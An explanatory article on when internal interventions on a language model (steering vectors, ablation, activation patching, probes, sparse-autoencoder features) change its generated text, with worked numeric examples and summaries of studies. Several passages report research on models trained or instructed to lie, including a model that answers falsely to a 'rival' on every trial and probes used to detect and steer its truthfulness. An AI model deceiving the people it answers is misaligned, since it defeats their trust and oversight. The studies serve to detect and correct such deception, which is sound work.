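# When do interventions on a language model's internal representations change its generated text?

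## What is an internal intervention, and by what steps could it reach the text?

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To compute those probabilities, the model first computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers can overwrite while it runs. Overwriting them is an internal intervention, or edit for short. An edit changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, which are the parameters set by training. Researchers make edits to find out which internal quantities an output depends on, or to control the output without retraining the model.

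The same edit can have very different effects depending on its strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified an internal feature associated with hair while a Gemma 2 model (one of Google's small open models) continued the words "She saw a". At a low setting, the continuation described a woman in black clothes without mentioning hair. At a middle setting, it described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high setting, it only repeated the word "hair". Explaining this requires knowing how a model gets from text to the next word.

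### From text to the next token

Researchers call the pieces tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to more than 100,000 of them. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In the four models that Raj steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), all fairly small, the list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in those models, and every layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

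h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + f_l

where a is the output of attention and f the output of a feed-forward network. The running sum h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever an edit puts there stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that offsets it. (The formula omits normalisation steps, which rescale the vector before each computation.)

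Attention is the only operation here that moves information between token positions, and it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention head, one of several units working in parallel in a layer, computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. A diagram in *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) shows the whole computation as a grid, with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, so information moves up and to the right.

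Keys and values at past positions stay fixed once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how, at each new step, the model processes only the newest token and compares its query with the stored keys.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last position's activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

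p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Lowering the temperature τ concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to p.

"Confidence" can mean two things here. Predictive confidence is how concentrated the next-token distribution p is, which researchers measure by a high top probability or low entropy, −Σ p log p. Verbal confidence is what the model states when asked how sure it is, such as "90 per cent", and is generated as ordinary tokens. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews methods that ask a model to compare its verbal confidence with a threshold before it answers. A model can have high predictive confidence while expressing doubt, for example when it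 puts 99 per cent probability on "perhaps" as the next token.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. It usually computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe changes nothing in the model. Its success shows that the activation carries the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this limitation at length. Because of it, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression.

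Steering adds a fixed direction v to the activation, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Contrastive activation addition, a common method, uses pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and sets v to the average difference between their activations. The value of α is hard to interpret by itself, because the typical length of an activation differs between layers and models. Raj therefore reports a relative dose, η = ‖αv‖ / r, where r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. At η = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

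Ablation removes what one component contributes. If c is the output of an attention head, the edit replaces it with c′ = 0 or with c′ = c̄, the head's average output over many inputs. Either replacement can have effects of its own. Rai and colleagues describe a component whose normal outputs lie on a circle. The average of those outputs is at the centre, a value the component never normally produces, so damage after the edit may come from that unusual value rather than from the missing contribution.

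Activation patching avoids some of this by copying a value from a real run on another input x*, so that h′(x) = h(x*). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves activations from the Louvre run, overwrites selected activations in the Colosseum run with them, and observes the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch changes that but not the language or the kind of question. Copying activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether the behaviour needs them. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting only one at a time changes nothing, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude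 that neither matters.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without anyone choosing a concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ_i z_i d_i

Most of the z_i are zero for any given token. Researchers label each feature by looking at which texts make its z_i large, "hair" for instance. To edit the activation, they can add αd_i to it, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), or set z_i to a chosen value, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). Adding αd_i shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the feature's current level. Arad and colleagues rebuild the whole activation from the altered z, which discards whatever part of the original the autoencoder failed to capture.

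### Four steps from an edit to the text

An invented model has three numbers in its residual stream and two possible next words. The prompt is "The soup was". At a middle layer, the activation on "was" is (6, 8, 0), a vector of length 10. The first number contributes to the logit of "cold" and the second to the logit of "hot". The third is 0 for foods and 5 for drinks, and nothing later in the model uses it. Without an edit, the later layers add (1, 1, 0), so the logits are 7 for "cold" and 9 for "hot", and the model writes "hot". Now a researcher adds α to the first number.

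| α | Dose | Activation after the edit | Activation after the last layer | Probability of "cold" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (6, 8, 0) | (7, 9, 0) | 12% | hot |
| 2 | 0.2 | (8, 8, 0) | (8.5, 9, 0) | 38% | hot |
| 4 | 0.4 | (10, 8, 0) | (10, 9, 0) | 73% | cold |

First, the edit has to change something the model uses. If the researcher had changed the third number instead, a probe for drinks would have responded perfectly, but the output would have stayed the same however large the change. In real models too, an edit's effect depends on its direction, not just its size. Across 109 steering settings, Raj's learned directions moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while random directions of the same length barely moved it.

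The edit then affects the logits by two routes. The first is direct. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logits are a linear function of the summed stream, so anything added to the stream is also added to the logits. In the example, this route adds the full α to the logit for "cold". The second route runs through the later layers, which compute their own outputs from the altered activation. In the example, those outputs subtract a quarter of α, so an edit of 2 raises the logit by 1.5. Other layers might have amplified the edit or cancelled it almost entirely.

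An edit can shift the logits without changing the generated word. At α = 2, the probability of "hot" has fallen from 88 to 62 per cent, but "hot" still has the higher logit, so greedy decoding prints the same text as before. Greedy decoding switches to "cold" only when the part of the edit that reaches the logits exceeds the original gap of 2 between them, which happens at an α of about 2.7. With sampling at temperature 1, the smaller edit would already produce "cold" in 38 runs out of 100 instead of 12.

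An edit can affect the text after that token in two ways. If it changed the word, the new word becomes input for everything that follows. For example, "The soup was hot" might continue with "so she waited", and "The soup was cold" with "so she sent it back". The edit can also affect later text when the word stayed the same, because the layers above the edit computed their keys and values on "was" from the altered activation, and those entries remain in the cache. Suppose that after "The soup was hot" the logits for the next word are 5.0 for "and" and 4.8 for "but". If attention to the altered entries adds 0.3 to "but", the text diverges one word later. An edit made after the last layer can affect the text only by changing the token generated at that step, because no keys or values are computed from the edited activation.

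The effect also depends on how often the researcher edits. Huang distinguishes an edit to the last prompt position, which acts directly on the first output token, from edits to every new token as the model writes. Most steering edits every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that these repeated edits build up across layers and tokens, so even a modest edit can lead to "oversteering" and degrade the text. They instead alter the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and the change affects later tokens through attention.

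### What counts as an effect

At α = 2 in the soup example, a researcher could report a strong effect or none at all, depending on what she measured. Published studies also differ in what they measure, and people often quote a result on one measure as if it were a result on another.

A probe's reading is the measure furthest from the text. Adding αv to an activation changes the score of a linear probe with weight vector w by α(w·v), before any sigmoid is applied, whatever the rest of the model does. If the researcher uses w as v, a positive α always raises the reading.

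Researchers can also measure an edit's effect closer to the output, on the next-token distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, such as those of "Paris" and "Rome", because the model's components add to logits roughly linearly. Probabilities are harder to compare, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it began. But the logit difference can mislead too. An edit that merely damages the model shrinks the differences between its logits, so if the wrong answer was ahead, the damage looks like progress towards the right one. To compare whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which registers any change, wanted or not.

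Many steering studies score a one-token answer, usually a choice between two options. The score can be the option the model picks, which doesn't change until the edit is large enough to flip the choice. It can also be a probability computed over the two options and no other tokens, as in Raj's main experiments. An edit could raise that score while making the model less likely to give either option.

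Users see free text, which is the hardest output to score. One early study steered a model towards weddings and counted words like "bride" and "honeymoon". *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) points out that no such list exists for more abstract behaviours, and that the unedited model's usual behaviour has to serve as the baseline. Coherence needs a separate check. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports both how often steering flipped an answer and how often the researchers' software could not extract an answer from the output, so that missing answers are not counted as flipped ones.

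Simpler measures, such as multiple-choice questions, are fairly good for ranking steering methods but worse for predicting how a particular edit will change free text. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), steering along the average difference between opposed examples did best on most datasets, both in multiple choice and in open answers. Raj chose settings using two-option questions, then applied them to open prompts. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 4, with the edit that produced it hidden. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he steered it up or down. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when he steered it down but did not rise when he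 steered it up. In 12 of 288 matched sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1, at least one response reached the limit of 4,096 tokens without finishing, a failure that can't be detected with two-option questions.

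## If a probe can read a feature, does changing that feature change the text?

Changing a feature that a probe can read often doesn't change the text, or changes it much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, when a person was born or how confident the model is. But training a probe doesn't test whether later layers use this information, so changing the activations along the direction the probe has learned may not change what the model writes.

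Editing along a probe's direction can fail to change the text as expected for several reasons. The probe may read a copy of the feature that has no effect on the model's later computation, like the third number in the soup example. It may have learned something that correlates with the feature. If the true statements in its training set are shorter than the false ones, a probe for truth can score well by reading length, and an edit along its direction may change the represented length but not the represented truth. Or the probe may have fitted noise, because with thousands of activation entries and limited examples, some directions match the labels by chance.

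### Removing a feature and adding one

*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, tested whether a model uses the properties that a probe can read. They erased a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They then passed the rest to the layer that predicts words and measured how much the predictions changed. High probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

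For a single direction v of length 1, the simplest form of erasure is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

which sets the activation's component along v to zero, so that a probe along v gives the same score for every input. Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. Steering tests whether more of it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Adding a feature can change the text even when removing it doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the soup model had a fourth number that was 0 on all ordinary text but fed into the logit for "cold". Adding 10 to it would make the model write "cold", but removing it would change nothing because it would already be 0. Conversely, if a behaviour needs two features at once, removing either stops it, but adding more of one doesn't start it. As with patching, a feature may affect the text even if removing it changes nothing, because another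 component may be able to do the same job.

Without editing anything, researchers can also check whether models with more readable features perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models and tested the models on BLiMP. This benchmark contains sentence pairs like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Probe accuracy did not clearly predict a model's score, either overall or on individual grammatical phenomena. Because the study compares models, it can't show that any one of them ignores the syntax in its activations.

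### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a truth probe matter for the model's behavior. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects, and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe, applied at layer 20 to the last prompt token, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

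They used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the probe's score into pieces. Each feature contributes its activity z_i times its direction d_i, so the score is

w·h ≈ Σ_i z_i (w·d_i)

apart from a constant. They ranked the features by the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. Separately, they ranked them by how steeply the gap between the logits of "True" and "False" responds to a small change in z_i. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, and the top 200 had 22. Chance would give 0.6 and 2.4, so the overlap is real but small.

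Next they removed groups of features by subtracting z_i d_i from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from broken text. The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 24 per cent when they removed probe-only features and by 5 per cent when they removed shared ones.

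The gap in flips between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter check, where the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the flips did not make the model honest.

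Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model does not ignore it. The probe could also help to find the influential features, provided Tiwari and colleagues accounted for how active each one was. A feature can align closely with the probe but be inactive on most statements, and removing it has no effect on those statements. So they trained a mask to pick the features that contributed most to the probe's actual scores, which depend on both a feature's activity (z_i) and its alignment with the probe (w·d_i). The table gives their averages over five runs.

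| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's actual scores | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest effect on the logits | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features chosen by the mask moved both the probe's score and the answers more than any other group, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Picking features from the probe's weights alone failed. Picking them by gradient alone also failed, partly because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change and doesn't account for how much of the feature there is to remove. The size of the edit doesn't explain the differences, since the 16 features best aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and the shared features for only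 5.7 per cent. These results come from one model, one layer and one-word answers.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

One cause is the way researchers fit probes. An ordinary least squares probe uses whatever weights minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, with a strength λ, which is a form of regularisation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that each method gives to a direction v. They take v from the principal components of the activations, which are axes along which the activations vary without being correlated:

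weight on v = cov(v, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n)

Here cov(v, f) is the covariance between the target f and the activation's coordinate along v, σ_v² is the variance along v, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares.

An unregularised linear probe can give a large weight to a direction unrelated to the target, because fitting divides each direction's covariance with the target by its variance. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Along a direction that the model uses, activations have a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance with the target of 1, so the weight is 1/4. Along an unrelated direction, the standard deviation is 0.01. The true covariance is zero, but the sample covariance is typically about 0.01 × 1 / √10,000 = 0.0001. Dividing by the variance, which is also 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1, four times the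 weight on the direction the model uses.

The meaningless direction now has four times the weight of the useful one. This hardly affects the probe's predictions, because activations barely vary along the meaningless direction. But an edit along the probe's direction moves the activations almost entirely along the meaningless one. With λ/n = 1, the useful direction's weight becomes 0.2 and the meaningless direction's becomes 0.0001, which removes the problem.

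Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes to predict birth year from activations at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they took two people, replaced the first person's component along it with the second's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the second person's. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping along it changes the output as intended, without training it to predict birth years.

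| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error in the output after a swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error was already 13.7 without any edit, so editing with the probe that read birth years best had no useful effect on the output. The ridge probe ended up close to the DAS direction, although its weights were trained only to predict birth years. However, the researchers chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose edits worked best. Beyond that value, the edits got worse again.

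Testing on new people would have revealed the problem with the unregularised probe, whose reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal it. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unregularised probe read held-out data about ten times more accurately than the best ridge probe, yet edits along it did almost nothing. Fitting the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, which rules out sampling noise, gave the same result. A slight covariance along a direction in which activations vary little is enough to skew the probe, whatever causes it. The analysis covers probes for continuous quantities, while most probes in practice are classifiers.

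Even a well-regularised probe's direction can differ from the best direction for steering. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept plus some unrelated fluctuation, and the second is the same fluctuation alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the fluctuation, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number, so when it is present the average activation moves along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

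Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each group. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for shared fluctuations, as in the two-number example. A large λ gives the plain mean difference that contrastive activation addition uses. To compare directions fairly, the researchers scaled every edit to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

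Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering it. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering. On truthfulness, the best probe moved the margin between true and false answers 21 to 64 per cent as far as the mean difference did. On sentiment it steered about as well, so an accurate probe isn't always a poor choice for steering. They measured these effects on the model's scores for given answers and words, and did not test the same edits on freely generated text about truth or sentiment.

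### Why the same direction works in one context and not another

A direction's effect also depends on the text the model is processing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by q, the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small edit v, they show that

change in q ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

where J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The subscript p means that each token counts in proportion to its current probability.

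Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how much the edit changes the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness, σ_p(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), so it is small when the concept's words are very unlikely. It is about 0.03 when q is 0.001 and 0.5 when q is 0.5. Alignment, the correlation between Jv and r, is high when the logits that rise belong to the concept's words. Because the three multiply, a small edit has little effect if any one of them is near zero.

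The researchers tested this with 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make an edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. In one example, they added a direction for green at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measured the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The last position had over three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Editing at that earlier word had 3.2 times the effect of editing at the last position.

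Information has low capacity if no later part of the model uses it. At a typical activation, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions in the residual stream. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only the directions with the highest capacity. Steering scores, which combined the concept's presence with fluency, improved by 17 to 118 per cent depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. So the ordinary probes had put much of their weight on directions that they hardly needed for detection and that had little effect on the output. However, the restricted probes often did no better than the mean difference, which is much easier to compute.

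### SAE features that detect and features that promote

SAE features raise the same problem, because their usual labels describe what they detect rather than how they affect the output. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which track tokens in the text so far, from output features, which promote particular tokens. To find both kinds, they use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final activation. This gives a list of 20 tokens for each feature.

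A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and see whether tokens on the list become likely:

S_out = P(with the edit) − P(without it), where P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here p and r are the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

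The hair feature from the earlier example has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At a high steering strength, it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". So an input feature can change the text by making the model write what usually follows the word it detects. Features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features, and those in the last third were mostly output features. Few features had high input and output scores.

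Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another language model rates responses from 0 to 2, this filter raised SAE steering scores on Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 in the researchers' own runs. The filter therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The researchers report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their filtered scores with those published by the benchmark's creators. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

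A follow-up by Jørgensen and Hansen, *Steering LLMs?*, suggests that poor labels caused much of the trouble. They took Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. On several forums, steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but less well than prompting. Also filtering the features by output score improved the results only modestly. Features chosen for detecting a topic were mostly good at promoting it too.

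This can be consistent with the results for probes, because an SAE has separate weights for reading a feature and writing it. Its encoder computes how active a feature is, and its decoder contains the direction d_i that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation. Steering uses the decoder direction. In the two-number example, an encoder could read the concept along (1, −1) while the decoder wrote it along (1, 0). *Steering LLMs?* gives a similar reason for preferring decoder directions but didn't test whether that reason explains its results.

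### Accurate probes that fail to steer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, a Gemma-2-9B model answered falsely on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had to distinguish the true bit from the expected answer, and its AUROC was 1.000.

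Steering with this second probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at doses up to 1.35, where the added vector is longer than a typical activation. Jayabahu also tested a model that had only been instructed to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged across the tested doses from 37 to 52 per cent with the more accurate probe's direction, and from 16 to 93 per cent with the ally-only probe's. The ally-only probe was poor at reading truth, but its direction influenced the answer more, perhaps because it partly encoded the answer the model was about to give.

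The null result is limited because a model that lies every time may have such a large logit margin that even editing a direction it uses can't flip the answer at these doses. In a Qwen2.5-14B model that had also learned to deceive through rewards, a dose of 2.18 raised the truthful rate to 57 per cent when the bit was 1. But the edit pushed the same way on every trial, so it may have favoured the answer "1", which is truthful whenever the bit is 1. Jayabahu notes that these tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

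Steering towards correct answers has also failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) concerns a model that passes activations through the same layers several times. A probe could predict from these activations whether the coming answer would be correct. The researcher tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make correct answers more frequent, including the probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. The edits affected the output for about 32 tokens, but none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One adapter's reward rose during training, but it did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

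A simpler explanation for this failure than a badly chosen direction is that the probe may predict success from signs that a question is easy. Adding those signs to the model's representation of a hard question doesn't supply an answer the model lacks.

### Steering where little can be read

Changing a feature can also change the text when a probe can't read that feature, though this happens less often than the title of *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) might suggest. The study used function vectors, which are computed by taking a model's average activation on prompts with correct worked examples of a task and subtracting its average on prompts with incorrect ones. Adding such a vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf compared the effect of adding these vectors with what the logit lens could find in the unedited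 model, across 12 tasks and 6 models.

Steering counted as successful if more than 10 per cent of answers were correct, and the logit lens if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the right one in more than 10 per cent of cases. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering succeeded in 10, only the logit lens succeeded in 3, and both failed in 1. One of the largest gaps was in naming capital cities with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88 per cent and the logit lens never exceeded 6 per cent.

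Nadaf argues that function vectors work as instructions rather than containing answers. They worked best in early layers, mostly 2 to 8, which leaves many later layers to carry out the task. Passing the vectors themselves through the logit lens gave meaningless lists of tokens, even for vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy. This fits the difference between input and output features, because an edit can work by changing what later layers compute without directly promoting any particular word.

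"Not decodable" here means only that the logit lens found nothing. A trained probe might have worked, but Nadaf deliberately used none. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token calculation, so it should find any answer the model is about to give. Yet with the vector added, it found the right capital in at most 8 per cent of cases. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in a short continuation, while the lens checked only one position. Many of the correct answers therefore probably began a token or more later.

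## What do later layers do to an edit before it reaches the output?

Later layers usually cancel part of an edit. How much remains depends on the edit's direction, its size and how many layers it passes through. In the soup example, the later layers subtracted a quarter of whatever the researcher added, and later layers in real models can remove much more. For small edits, the share lost is often roughly constant, so doubling the edit about doubles its effect. For large edits, the effect can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then change suddenly.

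### The puzzle of self-repair

Researchers noticed this opposition because ablations did less damage than they expected. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they calculated how much the attention output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with its value on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the lost direct contribution, even though an ablation can lower it further by disrupting later layers that use the output.

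Later layers can partly make up for an ablation, which is generally called self-repair and also known as the "Hydra effect". In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

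Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would produce it. It occurred in this model even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected as the cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to normalisation. This step divides an activation by its length, so an ablation that shortens the activation amplifies whatever is left in it. They traced another part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head and do so less when the head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

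### Opposition in undamaged models

Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged about −0.2 between adjacent layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition between adjacent layers was absent early in training and strengthened as training continued.

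To test whether one layer's output causes the next layer's opposition, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that output to between zero and twice its normal size. The opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often added a vector that pointed the same way as the missing one, especially early in the model. This was the end of a smooth trend that began in the undamaged model, though it would have looked like self-repair if they had only run the ablation. They caution that a separate repair mechanism could still contribute when the output is removed entirely.

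The opposition is selective, which matters for edits. If an edit changes a layer's input by a small vector v, the layer adds its own response Jv, where the matrix J describes how its output reacts to small changes. Let g be the share of the edit that the layer adds back along the edit's own direction. After the layer, the edit's size along that direction is

(1 + g) × its original size

A layer's response to an edit, measured along the edit's own direction and as a fraction of its size, is g. At g = −1 the layer removes the edit, at g = 0 it leaves the edit unchanged, and at g = 0.5 it strengthens the edit by half. Patrawala and colleagues measured g along the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The values clustered near −1 and near 0.5 when the next layer opposed what had been written, and near 0 when it didn't. The next layer can therefore change two edits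 of the same size by very different amounts. It can also respond in other directions, so an edit that is removed along its own direction may still have changed something else.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this idea. They also suggest that opposition from later layers explains why steering has sometimes required setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest natural activity. In their scaling tests, this opposition began to weaken once they amplified a layer's output to more than twice its normal size. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not run a steering experiment to test it.

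### Does ablation switch something on or release something?

Suppose a component adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, and later neurons respond by subtracting 7, which leaves 3. If a researcher deletes the component, the subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by 3 rather than 10. This looks like 70 per cent repair, although no backup mechanism has switched on. If the later neurons instead do nothing until the component is deleted, and then add 7, the logit falls from 10 to 7, which is also a drop of 3.

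Weakening a component, unlike deleting it, can show whether later neurons always oppose it or a backup switches on at some threshold. If the neurons always oppose it, halving the component's output halves the amount they subtract. A backup with a threshold would instead be either off or fully on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact, and the researchers kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53 to 57 per cent.

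They described every edit to the core as a dose. If a neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the edit sets it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, so there is no edit. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner's activation. (The relative dose η from earlier is different, because there 0 means no edit.)

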